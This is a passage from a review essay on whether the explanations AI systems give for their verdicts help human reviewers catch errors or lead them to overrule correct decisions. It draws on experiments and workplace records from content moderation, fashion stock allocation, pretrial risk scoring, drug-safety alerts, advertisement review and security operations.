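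The measure of accuracy was also imperfect, because it compared the moderators' decisions with crowdworkers' labels, although platforms normally treat trained moderators as the standard. The result on time is more reliable, but it also depended on practice. All three moderators who were slower with the tags had used the tagged screen first. Calabrese and colleagues suspect that everyone needed time to get used to the posts, which nearly half the moderators said differed from the ones they usually review.

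The biggest limit is that people, not software, prepared the explanations. The correct tags came from a research dataset labelled by human annotators. For the wrong explanations, the researchers used simple rules to produce believable errors, then reviewed and edited them by hand. They avoided automatic tags because the best model they could find, from 2022, scored only 53% on a standard measure of how well its tags matched the human ones.

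The 7.4% saving therefore applies to tags that are mostly correct. If half the tags were wrong, moderators would have to work out which ones to believe and might soon stop looking at them. Even in the experiment, where four in five explanations were correct, moderators who spotted the errors complained.

### Two kinds of difficulty

The maze experiments suggest that reasons help most with hard cases. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found the opposite. Their 200 online participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI suggested a profession, and 97 participants also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against its suggestion. Each participant saw 14 right suggestions and five wrong ones.

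The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed without AI:

difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

Here a is the share of people who chose the most popular answer, and 0.2 is the lowest this share can be with five professions. If 84% of people choose "surgeon", the difficulty is 0.2. If 52% do, it is 0.6.

At the easiest end of the difficulty scale, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about three times as high without highlights as with them (95% interval 1.3 to 6.8). The benefit shrank as difficulty rose, and the estimates imply that it disappeared at a difficulty of about 0.5. On the hardest biographies, people who saw highlights accepted wrong suggestions more often, if anything.

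The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different kinds of difficulty. A large maze takes a long time to search, but anyone can recognise the right path once it is shown. A biography takes only a minute to read, but it can be hard to classify because two answers seem plausible. Suppose the AI highlights "patients" and "operating" in the biography of a surgeon who also teaches. Readers who can't decide between surgeon and professor have probably noticed those words already, and the highlights don't indicate how much weight to give them.

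Tagging a threat buried in a thread of 400 comments would save a moderator most of the work, because the threat, like the answer to the large maze, is hard to find but easy to recognise. But if a joke may or may not be an insult, a tag leaves her as unsure as before, as with the ambiguous biography. Zhang and colleagues suggest using highlights for easy, high-volume decisions, such as clear-cut moderation cases, and doubt that they will help with difficult medical diagnoses.

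Their evidence is fairly thin. The effect of highlights on acceptance depended significantly on difficulty (p = 0.039), but their effect on accuracy did not (p = 0.118). When the researchers split the biographies into easy, medium and hard and allowed for what people chose without AI, the difference between the two groups was not significant at any level of difficulty. They also analysed only the wrong suggestions, so the highlights may have helped people tell right from wrong on easy cases, or may just have changed their threshold by making them warier of every suggestion.

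### When the evidence is one click away

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) let people inspect the evidence behind an AI's verdicts, half of which were wrong. Their 208 online participants looked at eight claims, such as that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it. The AI classified each claim as true or false and gave a certainty score. Participants then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research.

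One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and score restated in a sentence. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had used, so the experiment measured the effect of the explanations but not of access to evidence. The d′ values in the table are derived from the group averages.

| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Discrimination (d′) | Participants who opened all the evidence |
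|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 | 83% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 | 57% |
| Of the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 | 55% |

All three groups could tell right verdicts from wrong ones much better than Lai and Tan's participants, whose d′ was about 0.2. The explanations did not significantly change how often people used the verdicts. People checked the AI's work, but they relied mainly on the documents, which they named as a basis for 68% of their decisions.

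People who read explanations were less likely to open all the documents, but they judged about as well. The explanations often quoted or summarised the evidence, so they may have spared people some reading, as we would expect if reviewers use reasons to check the verdict. So the drop in checking that worried Rollwagen and colleagues in the nurse-scheduling study does not necessarily make decisions worse.

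Some people also checked the explanations themselves. One participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." Others compared the explanation with the documents and trusted the AI less when the two didn't match.

Convenience probably mattered too. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. In this experiment the documents opened in the same window, and all but three of the 208 participants opened at least one.

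However, the conditions were generous. Participants had up to five minutes per claim, while a Snapchat moderator spends 18 seconds on a post. They could also choose "do more research" without having to do the research. In trial sessions that asked only whether a claim was true, people often read the documents and ignored the AI, which suggests that reviewers may have little use for a stated reason when they can easily read the evidence. The researchers then changed the question and added the time limit to draw attention back to the AI.

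Checking also depends on the quality of the evidence. The researchers removed the names of the sources, and some participants judged credibility by whether a document contained statistics. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also reports a link between distrust and checking, but it reprints this experiment, so it is not separate support.

### Seeing how the model works

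In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018) found that people caught fewer of a model's mistakes when they could see exactly how it worked. One might expect the opposite if people use reasons to check verdicts. Across four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple model that adds up a dollar amount for each feature. Some participants saw these amounts, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only the resulting price. One version of the model used two features and another used eight, but both predicted the same price for almost every apartment.

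Participants who saw the amounts in the two-feature model were better at guessing what it would predict, so they understood it. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the price from the eight-feature model. Following the predictions more closely on ordinary apartments would have helped, because the model was more accurate than the participants there.

To test whether people noticed mistakes, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues made up a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, although few people would pay that much for them in so small a home. Participants who saw the amounts the model added stayed closer to its inflated price than those who did not. The made-up apartment has no true price, but people without any model gave lower estimates. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people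 who saw the amounts also made larger errors. Both results held in a second experiment with lower prices, closer to those in the rest of the United States.

The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, some participants also saw a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and seeing the amounts essentially no longer put them at a disadvantage. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the amounts corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. The third experiment also changed the order of the apartments, so the early estimates may not be the only reason for the improvement.

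These results are strong evidence against the idea that transparency in itself helps people catch errors. Even with the note, participants who saw the amounts did no better than those who did not. The results are weaker evidence against the checking view, because the amounts give people nothing to verify. They accurately reflect the model's calculation, and they add up correctly even when the total is absurd. To catch the mistake, a person has to notice the three bathrooms and realise that the model ignores how that number compares with the number of bedrooms, but the amounts don't draw attention to either of these things.

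This defence excludes most of the explanations that researchers have tested, including the ranked factors that fraud analysts saw. Fok and Weld accept this and think that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. The checking view is therefore well supported only for a small class of reasons.

### What makes a reason checkable

Reviewers can check a reason only if it is specific enough to be wrong about the case in front of them. If a tag marks "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison, a moderator can see at a glance whether the tag is correct. She can't do this with the generic text of a rule, which doesn't refer to the particular post.

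A stated reason also has to direct the reviewer to a place in the case. The list of directions through the maze was specific, but people had to match each step to the maze themselves, and the list did not help them. A fraud analyst given the reason "recent account changes" has to search for the changes herself. If the reason is "Delivery address changed at 14:02, four minutes before the payment", with a link to the entry in the account log, she only has to read one line.

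Reasons help reviewers check a verdict only if checking takes much less time than judging the case afresh, so the same reason can be worth reading in one job and not in another. Reading a rationale at MIT Solve took about a minute, which could be worthwhile for a 30-page application, but a Snapchat moderator could judge three posts in that time.

Even a reason with all these properties may let a reviewer verify only part of a verdict. The tag on "are parasites" is correct even when a journalist is quoting the phrase to condemn it, and a moderator who checks only the tag will remove the post. Fok and Weld describe a similar problem in a maze where the task is to find the nearest of three exits. A path to one exit is easy to trace but doesn't show that the others are further away. They expect people would benefit from seeing the shortest path to each exit. In moderation, the equivalent would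 be to tag the journalist's condemnation as well as the slur.

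## The view that reasons give reviewers grounds to overrule the system

A reviewer can confirm that a reason is true and still think it a bad one. Suppose a fraud analyst sees a payment flagged because the merchant is foreign. The merchant is foreign, but the customer bought a flight to that country last week, and the analyst knows that travellers often set off false alarms. She approves the payment. If the screen had shown only "likely fraud", she would have had no stated reason to dispute and might have declined it.

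On this view, reviewers judge the system's reasons by their own theory of the task and treat any that conflict with it as grounds for an override. If the theory is good, the extra overrides will mainly correct wrong verdicts, but otherwise reviewers will also reject more correct ones. The MIT Solve screeners who looked further into an application before overriding the AI may have been testing its reasons in this way.

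If this view is right, reviewers will override the system more often when it gives its reasons. This differs from algorithm aversion, since an averse reviewer would override the system's decisions without them too.

### Stocking shops at a fashion company

DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, tested something close to this at Tapestry, the company that then owned Coach, Kate Spade and Stuart Weitzman. Its allocators decide how many of each product to send to each store. If they send too few, the store runs out and loses sales.

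Allocators made half of their decisions with an interpretable model, according to Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*. This model took a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. Suppose a store sold 10, 14 and then 24 of a handbag, and the weights were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 (all of these numbers are invented):

recommendation = 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 14 + 0.5 × 24 = 18.2, or about 18 bags

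An allocator can redo this sum and see that the latest week pushed the figure up. For the other half of the decisions, a machine-learning model made the recommendations by looking for patterns in 16 weeks of data, including promotions and holidays, and allocators had no simple rule to inspect. Both models made recommendations that conflicted with the allocators' first judgements.

Allocators accepted more recommendations from the model they couldn't interpret. Where the two models performed about equally well, overruling the interpretable one led to more stockouts, fewer items sold and lower revenue. Brown reports the direction of these differences but not their size. Still, the results suggest that allocators were replacing good recommendations with worse decisions of their own.

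To find out why, DeStefano and colleagues held 31 interviews with 14 employees: ten decision-makers, two managers and two algorithm developers. Allocators who got a surprising recommendation from the interpretable model tried to work out what had gone wrong, and often made up a story linking the sales figures to the result. In the handbag example, an allocator might decide that one customer had bought ten bags as gifts, and send 12 bags instead of 18. If demand was really rising, the store would run out. The researchers call this overconfident troubleshooting, because the allocators thought they understood the process better than they did.

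The other model gave allocators little to troubleshoot. They also knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test it, which they took as a sign that it was sound. The researchers attribute the higher acceptance to both together.

This makes the experiment a weak test of the view. The models differed in how much data they used and who had worked on them, as well as in whether allocators could see the workings. An allocator might sensibly prefer a model that takes account of holidays, even if the simpler one does just as well. *The risk of algorithm transparency* suggests another explanation, reporting that people use advice much less when the algorithm behind it seems too simple, but not significantly less when it seems too complex. If so, the allocators might have accepted a more elaborate visible rule. A company could separate these explanations by giving allocators the same model's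 recommendations with and without its workings.

The study does not seem to have appeared in an academic journal since 2022, but in *Harvard Business Review published a new article*, Georgetown University announces a magazine article based on it.

The result also contrasts with the apartment-price experiments, in which people who could see a simple model's workings stayed closer to its inflated price. Those participants were members of the public with no particular theory of the housing market, whereas Tapestry's allocators were professionals with their own theories about what sells.

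### Guessing who is a professor

*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022; published at a conference in 2024) reports a cleaner comparison, which kept the AI's verdicts the same and changed only the reasons. Its 600 online participants read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher, with a small bonus for each correct answer. One group saw only the AI's verdict, while two others also saw highlights on the words that most influenced it.

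The highlights came from two models. One used job-related words, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The other used words that predict gender, both obvious ones, such as "she" and "husband", and less obvious ones, such as "dance" and "engineering". The researchers chose biographies on which the models agreed. They also used a simple type of model so that the highlights would accurately show which words it used.

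The AI was right about eight of the 14 people. Its six mistakes followed stereotypes. It classified three professors who were women as teachers, and three teachers who were men as professors.

Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that participants who saw gender words highlighted overrode 4.5 percentage points more verdicts than those who saw job-related words highlighted. The gender-word group also overrode significantly more correct verdicts than people who saw no highlights. They were more likely to reject "teacher" for a woman, whether she was a teacher or a professor, and somewhat more likely to reject a correct "professor" for a man.

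Participants who saw the job-related words, by contrast, corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes about men than people who saw only the verdict. A highlighted "research" looks like a respectable reason to call someone a professor, so it may have made the stereotyped mistakes more convincing, as the persuasion view would predict.

Neither kind of highlight improved accuracy. Participants were right 59.5% of the time with the verdict alone, 56.9% with job-related words highlighted and 58.0% with gender words highlighted, and the differences were not statistically significant. A highlighted "she" shows what the model used, but it doesn't help anyone work out whether the woman works at a school or a university. Gender words accompanied both right and wrong verdicts, so participants who objected to them overrode more of both.

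It is harder to say whether the decisions became fairer. De-Arteaga told ScienceBlog, in *AI Decision Explanations May Not Improve Human Oversight, Study Finds*, that the process doesn't lead people to "better quality decisions or fairer decisions", but the paper's results are more mixed. Participants who saw only the verdict misclassified 41.3% of women professors as teachers, compared with 21.9% of men professors, a gap of about 19 points. Explanations citing gender words cut that gap to 9.7 points, while those citing job-related words widened it.

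Gender words therefore made the decisions fairer by the standard of equal error rates. But this was partly because participants misclassified more men professors, and they were no better at telling which verdicts were wrong. The risk of missing out on a suitable job advert fell for women professors and rose for men professors.

After the task, participants rated the AI's fairness. The average was 3.53 out of 5 with job-related words and 2.54 with gender words. Participants who gave the lowest ratings had overridden 52% of verdicts, compared with 31% for those who gave the highest. In the gender-words group, as ratings fell, overrides of right verdicts rose about as fast as overrides of wrong ones. This fits the idea that people overrule a system because they object to its reasons, although some may have rated the AI harshly because they had often disagreed with it.

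### Risk scores before trial

Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, tested whether people make better use of reasons that concern an individual's record. Their 559 online participants in the United States each rated, from 0 to 10, how likely 30 real defendants were to commit another crime before trial. One group saw only the defendant's profile. The others also saw a model's risk score, either alone or with one of four explanations.

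Two of the explanations were factual. One listed the features that raised or lowered the defendant's score, such as age or earlier convictions, and the other gave only the most influential feature in each direction. The other two were counterfactual and showed three altered profiles that would have changed the model's answer. For example, the model might have rated the same defendant low risk if he had been 20 years older. One version could change any of six features, and the other could change only age, earlier convictions and the seriousness of the charge.

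For each prediction, participants scored 1 − (forecast − outcome)², where the forecast is a probability and the outcome is 1 if the person reoffended and 0 if not. The researchers then compared participants' average score with the model's:

gain = (score with help − score without help) / (model's score − score without help)

A gain of 0 means that the help made no difference, and 1 means that participants did as well as the model.

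| What participants saw besides the profile | Gain |
|---|---|
| Risk score alone | 0.56 |
| Score and all listed features | 0.54 |
| Score and top features | 0.47 |
| Score and counterfactuals, any feature | 0.45 |
| Score and counterfactuals, three features | 0.38 |

No explanation significantly improved on the score alone. But on the defendants the model got wrong, people who saw the counterfactuals with any feature did better than people who saw only the score. The counterfactuals may have led people to depart from the model more often, which helps when it is wrong and hurts when it is right. The evidence that they hurt when the model was right is weak, because the lower overall gain could have been due to chance.

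Participants' comments show how a stated reason can lead people to dispute a score. One complained that the algorithm would have given a lower score if the defendant had had *more* juvenile charges. Someone who saw only a score of 7 could not have found this fault. Another participant lowered the risk estimate when a defendant was close to the age at which the model's answer would have changed, which seems reasonable for a borderline case.

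Participants also had objections of their own. One assumed that the algorithm had learned racial bias, so tended to lower its scores for African-American defendants. The model did not use race, though other features can partly stand in for it. In every group that saw the score, participants adjusted it downwards more for Black defendants than for white ones. The difference was smallest (0.15) when they saw only the score and largest (0.59) when they also saw counterfactuals that could change any feature. These altered profiles may have made it easier for people to act on a suspicion they already had.

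### Longer explanations offer more to dispute

If reviewers look for something to disagree with, a long explanation gives them more chances to find it. Suppose a reviewer has a 10% chance of objecting to each factor, independently of the others. The chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.9ⁿ for n factors, which is 19% for two factors and 47% for six.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) compares full explanations with shorter, contrastive ones. BDI agents are programs that choose actions according to explicit beliefs, goals and preferences. A full explanation gives everything that led to an action, while a contrastive one covers only why the agent chose it over a particular alternative. In an example about fetching coffee, the full explanation of why an agent took its own staff card has six factors, while the explanation of why it took its own card instead of a colleague's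 has only two.

Winikoff analysed 104 responses from participants who read about a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, each in three scenarios. They saw full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. On a five-point scale, median trust without an explanation was 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone. With full explanations it was between 3.0 and 3.17 for both, but the drop was not statistically significant. In two of the six scenarios, however, people given full explanations were significantly less likely to believe the system had acted correctly.

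Contrastive explanations produced significantly more trust than full ones, with medians of 3.5 and 3.67. Winikoff suggests that long or complex explanations may reduce trust. People might trust them less because they find faults, but they might just as easily be tired of reading. The experiment measured attitudes and gave participants no decisions to override, but Winikoff cites earlier work by Kaptein and colleagues in which people given explanations were less likely to follow a system's recommendation.

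### When a disliked reason justifies an override

A visible reason helps most when it shows what the system left out. An allocator who knows that a model uses only the past three weeks of sales knows that it doesn't account for next week's promotion. If she sends more bags than it recommends to allow for the promotion, she is adding information, which is different from deciding without evidence that last week's sales were a fluke.

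An irrelevant reason is grounds for suspicion, but how much depends on how much more often it accompanies wrong flags than right ones. Suppose 80% of a system's hate-speech flags are right, so the odds that a flag is right are 4 to 1. One flag gives the reason "contains the word *immigrants*", which appears with 10% of right flags and 40% of wrong ones. That reason lowers the odds to 1 to 1. The moderator should read the post closely, but if she overrides every such flag, she will be wrong half the time. For example, she would wrongly clear "Immigrants are parasites", which breaks the rule even if the system reacted only to the first word.

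Extra overrides can still be worthwhile when accepting a wrong verdict does much more harm than overriding a right one, for example when a pharmacist reviews a system that approves prescriptions.

Some reasons are unacceptable even when the verdict is accurate. Many countries forbid employers to treat candidates differently because of their sex. A recruiter who learns that a system classed a woman as a teacher because her biography contains the word "she" has good grounds to disregard the verdict. But if the recruiter then reclassifies every such woman as a professor, gender still decides the outcome. The recruiter would do better to read the biography as if the system had given no verdict, and may well still conclude that the woman is a teacher.

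A respectable reason doesn't make a system fair, either. Both models in the biography experiment made the same stereotyped mistakes, yet people thought the one whose reasons were job-related words was fairer. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that removing gender from a model doesn't guarantee fair results and isn't always necessary for them, and that including it sometimes helps a disadvantaged group. Developers can also design explanations that hide a model's use of gender. To find out whether a system treats groups differently, someone has to compare its error rates for those groups over many cases, which a reviewer can't do from the reason given for a single case.

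Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested showing people this kind of comparison. Their 48 non-expert participants decided whether to grant parole to candidates adapted from real criminal records. They did this unaided, with an AI recommendation that was right half the time, and with the recommendation plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. The average gap between a participant's accuracy for African-American and white candidates fell from 26.6 points unaided to 16.7 with the recommendation and 11.1 with the chart added.

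Most of this improvement in fairness could come from the unequal numbers of decisions in each condition, rather than from the kind of reason participants were given. They made eight decisions alone, 16 with the recommendation and 32 with the chart, and small samples produce large gaps by chance. Someone who was right 60% of the time about both groups would show average gaps in accuracy between them of about 27, 19 and 14 points in the three conditions. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers did not matter, but a better test would give participants the same number of decisions in each condition.

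## Whether the experiments match what happens at work

Most people in these experiments judged a few dozen cases in one sitting, and their decisions affected nobody. A hospital doctor may see hundreds of drug alerts a month, learns which kinds are usually pointless, and faces the consequences of each decision. Employers keep records of such decisions, so researchers can look for the same patterns at work, but nobody designed the records to show how a stated reason affects a decision.

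### What work records hold

A typical workplace record shows which alerts a reviewer accepted or overrode, how long each took, and sometimes a reason that the reviewer chose from a menu or typed. It doesn't show what the reviewer would have decided without the alert. The recorded times can also include time spent away from the alert. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, timed how long security analysts at a university took to close 108 cases. The times ranged from 2.2 minutes to about five days, because the clock kept running when an analyst turned to another alert or went home.

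A bigger problem is that organisations don't assign reasons to alerts at random. Suppose a hospital's allergy alerts describe the patient's past reaction, while its duplicate-drug alerts say only "duplicate therapy". If doctors accept 40% of the allergy alerts and 5% of the others, the more specific reason may have persuaded them. But allergy alerts may also be right more often and warn of worse harm, in which case doctors who looked only at the prescription and the patient's record would accept more of them too.

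Severity levels make comparisons even harder. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes a system with three levels used in American primary care. A level 1 alert warned of a life-threatening interaction between two drugs, and the doctor had to drop one of them to continue. A level 2 alert warned of likely serious injury, but the doctor could override it by choosing a reason from a menu. Level 3 alerts covered less serious interactions and did not interrupt the doctor. If doctors complied with more level 1 alerts than level 2 alerts, the difference might have had nothing to do with the wording, since level 1 gave them no choice.

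### Drug-safety alerts

Drug-safety alerts provide the longest record. When a doctor enters a prescription, software checks it against the patient's other drugs, allergies, age and test results. An alert is in effect a recommendation to change the prescription, and the stated reason is usually a fixed rule, such as one about an interaction between two named drugs.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and experts judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. The studies covered different alerts, wards and patients, so these wide ranges are little help in estimating the rates at a typical hospital.

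Comparing kinds of alert within a single study is more informative. One study in the review, by Nanji and colleagues, covered outpatients from 2009 to 2011. The last two columns of the table can be worked out from the first two.

| Reason for the alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Rightly overridden, per 100 alerts | Wrongly overridden, per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy to the drug | 77.4% | 92% | 71 | 6 |
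| Poor kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 9 | 69 |
| Interaction with another drug | 60.2% | 12% | 7 | 53 |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 23 | 5 |

Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts almost equally often, but they were nearly always right to override the allergy alerts and nearly always wrong to override the kidney alerts. Similar override rates therefore don't show that the two reasons carried equal weight. It isn't clear from the figures why doctors overrode so many kidney alerts. Those alerts may have given less convincing reasons, or the doctors may have thought the risk was small. Poly and colleagues report whether overrides were appropriate but not whether acceptances were, so we can't calculate discrimination.

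Studies also differ on how many overrides they count as appropriate. In Nanji's study, experts judged 12% of overrides of interaction alerts appropriate. Slight and colleagues, including Nanji, reported 68.2% for primary care in the same years. Experts within each study usually agreed closely, so the gap probably comes from different criteria and samples. Slight and colleagues, for instance, took their 496 overrides from the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often.

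Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues examined 4.4 million alerts from two Riyadh hospitals between June 2015 and December 2017 (*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, 2022). Doctors overrode 95.2% of them. Almost 80% of the alerts were about duplicate drugs, and a doctor could set off several by combining tablets of different strengths to make a 9 mg dose of warfarin.

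In the hospitals' two kinds of allergy alert, a difference in merit could easily be mistaken for a response to wording. Doctors overrode 91.3% of "drug allergy" alerts but only 49.3% of "new drug allergy" alerts. The word "new" may have made them stop and think, but they also had better grounds for overriding the first kind. Two pharmacists checked 37 overrides of each kind and judged 62% of the "drug allergy" overrides appropriate, compared with 43% of the "new drug allergy" overrides. By those estimates, at least 57% of all "drug allergy" alerts deserved an override, compared with at least 21% of "new drug allergy" alerts. The samples are small, so the exact figures are uncertain.

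A doctor can be right to override a correct alert. Across all types, the pharmacists judged that 246 of 307 overridden alerts had followed the software's rules correctly, and that doctors had been right to override 244, so at least 183 alerts (60%) were in both groups. For example, two drugs may interact as the alert says, but the doctor plans to monitor the patient and thinks the benefit outweighs the risk. She may have read the reason, believed it and still overridden the alert, so a 95% override rate doesn't show that doctors ignore reasons.

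Poly and colleagues sensibly recommend explaining the rationale for each alert so that doctors don't override important ones. But all 23 studies were observational, and none randomly varied an alert's wording or severity level, so they can't show whether a better explanation would change what doctors do. The records also date from 2017 or earlier, before hospitals could have a language model write a separate explanation for each patient.

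### The reasons doctors give for overriding

Many systems ask doctors to explain why they overrode an alert, but the answers may not show how they weighed it. In Riyadh, doctors had to choose a reason from a menu and could then type a comment. They chose "physician approved override" for 43.4% of overrides and "no overridden reason selected" for 37.7%. The first is true of any override a physician makes, so a doctor who chooses it is giving the system a placebic reason.

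Doctors typed comments for only about 0.3% of overrides, and 68% of those comments were meaningless characters, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". The meaningless comments are weak evidence of how carefully doctors considered the alerts. They account for only about one override in 460, and a doctor who had considered an alert carefully might still type nonsense to get past a text box.

Slight and colleagues checked the reasons prescribers chose from a menu when overriding alerts against patients' charts. The most common reason was "will monitor as recommended". Among 121 appropriate overrides with that reason, the prescriber ordered the necessary test in time in only 43 (35.5%). The charts supported "patient has already tolerated combination" more often, in 63 of 78 cases (80.8%). Prescribers were therefore more accurate about patients' histories than about their own future actions, though this sample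 of frequent overriders may not be typical.

A menu can also hide good reasons. In 80 cases the prescriber chose "other" and typed no explanation, but in 70 of those the notes contained a possible reason, often that the patient had taken both drugs before.

The most common override reasons in Poly and colleagues' review were also that the doctor would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. Neither contradicts the warning that the drugs interact, so a doctor who chooses one sincerely has accepted the alert's stated reason. But the doctor may instead have picked the first option that let the prescription through, and the recorded choice would be the same.

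### Flagged scenes in video advertisements

The drug alerts gave standard reasons, whereas newer systems can describe what is wrong with a particular case. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026) studied such a system at Anoki, which uses AI to generate 15-second advertisements from online product listings. Generated scenes often get the product wrong, for instance by adding a pocket to trousers. AI models therefore check each scene, and human reviewers decide whether to approve, edit or reject the advertisement.

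Each finding lists the scene, the kind of problem and the evidence. For one smartwatch, the AI reported that the strap buckle was bright silver when the real one is dark blue. The finding therefore contains both a verdict ("product wrong") and a stated reason. A thumbs up copies the finding into the reviewer's answer, and a thumbs down rejects it. Reviewers must vote on every finding before submitting a review.

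Five of the company's reviewers checked 120 advertisements for 20 products, containing 562 scenes. They marked the product wrong in 60% of scenes, counting the majority's answer where several people reviewed the same advertisement. Two reviewers later judged 60 of the same advertisements with the findings hidden. They marked the product wrong in 26% of scenes on average, compared with 58% when reviewers had seen the findings.

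One of the two reviewers went through the 60 advertisements twice. This reviewer marked the product wrong on 57% of scenes with the findings shown, and on 19% about two weeks later with the findings hidden. Any memory of the findings would have made the difference smaller. The other reviewer, who had never seen the advertisements before, marked the product wrong on 33% of scenes.

Fatigue explains only a little of the difference. With the findings hidden, the reviewer who worked both ways marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 advertisements, 21% in the next 20 and 12% in the last 20, and the median time per review fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With the findings shown, the rates were 61%, 50% and 59%. The gap was already 36 points in the first 20 advertisements, before the reviewer's attention had faded much.

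The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reason, though. Hiding the findings removed the flag, the verdict and the reason together. It also changed the work, because reviewers without findings had to notice a problem and select the scene themselves, while those with findings could record the same problem with one click. To measure the reason's effect, Anoki would need a third version of the screen that showed only "product wrong" beside the scene.

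The reviewers accepted 90% of findings about garbled text on a product but only 61% of findings about its shape, colour, logo or markings, and all five accepted the garbled-text findings more often. A reviewer can check garbled text by looking at the label, but to check a shape she has to compare a moving product with several catalogue photos. This difference is what we would expect if reviewers use reasons to check verdicts. But the AI may have been right more often about text, and Agarwaal and colleagues don't report its precision (the share of its flags that were right) for each kind of finding.

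Reviewers also rejected 153 of the 187 flags for mispronounced words, so they were not approving everything they were shown. In a separate set of narration from an earlier voice system, only 28 of 90 such flags were correct.

### Why the acceptance rate doesn't measure over-reliance

Overall, reviewers accepted 75% of the findings about products. On a separate set of 120 scenes, which people had labelled without seeing the AI's output, 26 of the AI's 56 flags were right (46%). The two percentages come from different advertisements, and the AI flagged 70% of scenes in the main review compared with 47% in the labelled set, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show that reviewers wrongly accepted at least 29% of the findings.

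Precision depends on how many scenes have defects:

precision = (share of scenes with defects × share of defects flagged) / share of scenes flagged

In the labelled set, the AI flagged 26 of the 29 defective scenes and 30 of the 91 sound ones. In the main review, it flagged 70% of the scenes. If it worked equally well there, about 65% of those scenes were defective and about 84% of its flags were correct, so reviewers who accepted 75% of its findings accepted, if anything, too few. If instead only 24% of the scenes were defective, as in the labelled set, and the AI still caught nine in ten defects but raised more false flags, only 31% of its flags were correct and most of the acceptances were mistakes.

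Nobody independently labelled the scenes in the main review, so there is no way to choose between these possibilities. Agarwaal and colleagues say they can't tell how many of the added marks are right or how much of the acceptance is over-trust. Even if they knew the precision, they wouldn't know whether reviewers had accepted the right findings.

Reviewers agreed more often on product problems that the AI had flagged. Only 12% of those had the support of just one reviewer, compared with 90% of the problems it had missed. The flags may have pointed everyone to real defects that are easy to overlook, or everyone may have followed the same flags. The reviewers' recorded explanations can't show which happened, because a thumbs up copied the AI's description of the problem into the record, and reviewers kept that description in 91% of cases.

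### Security analysts who ask for explanations

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examines what people ask for at work when they can choose. It covers 3,090 usable queries that 45 security analysts sent to the language model GPT-4 during their work between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked at eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' networks for attacks.

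Analysts most often wanted help understanding or writing computer commands, which accounted for 31% of queries. They would typically paste in an unfamiliar command from a log and ask what it does. Another 22% of queries were for help with writing, such as rewording an incident description, and 11% concerned code. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used GPT-4 to make sense of evidence and kept the important decisions for themselves. According to *AI cybersecurity study*, a summary from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, the analysts preferred evidence and context that supported their own decisions.

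The queries are only partial evidence of what the analysts preferred. GPT-4 had no access to the company's security systems, and the analysts were not allowed to give it confidential data, so they could ask about one command but could rarely hand over a whole case and ask for a verdict. Use was also uneven, with one analyst sending about 600 queries and 34 of the 45 analysts using the system little. Still, the two most common tasks stayed the same when the researchers left out the heaviest users.

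GPT-4 also gave these analysts no verdict to accept or override, so the study can't show how much weight they gave to reasons. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) points out that the usage figures don't measure the quality or accuracy of investigations. CSIRO plans to follow how the analysts use GPT-4 over two years and compare the logs with the analysts' own accounts.

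In *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026), security practitioners said it is often hard to trust a report that leaves out its assumptions and analytical grounds. The university study by Banstola and colleagues is useful because such statements need to be checked against the decisions people make.

### When the system also gives a verdict

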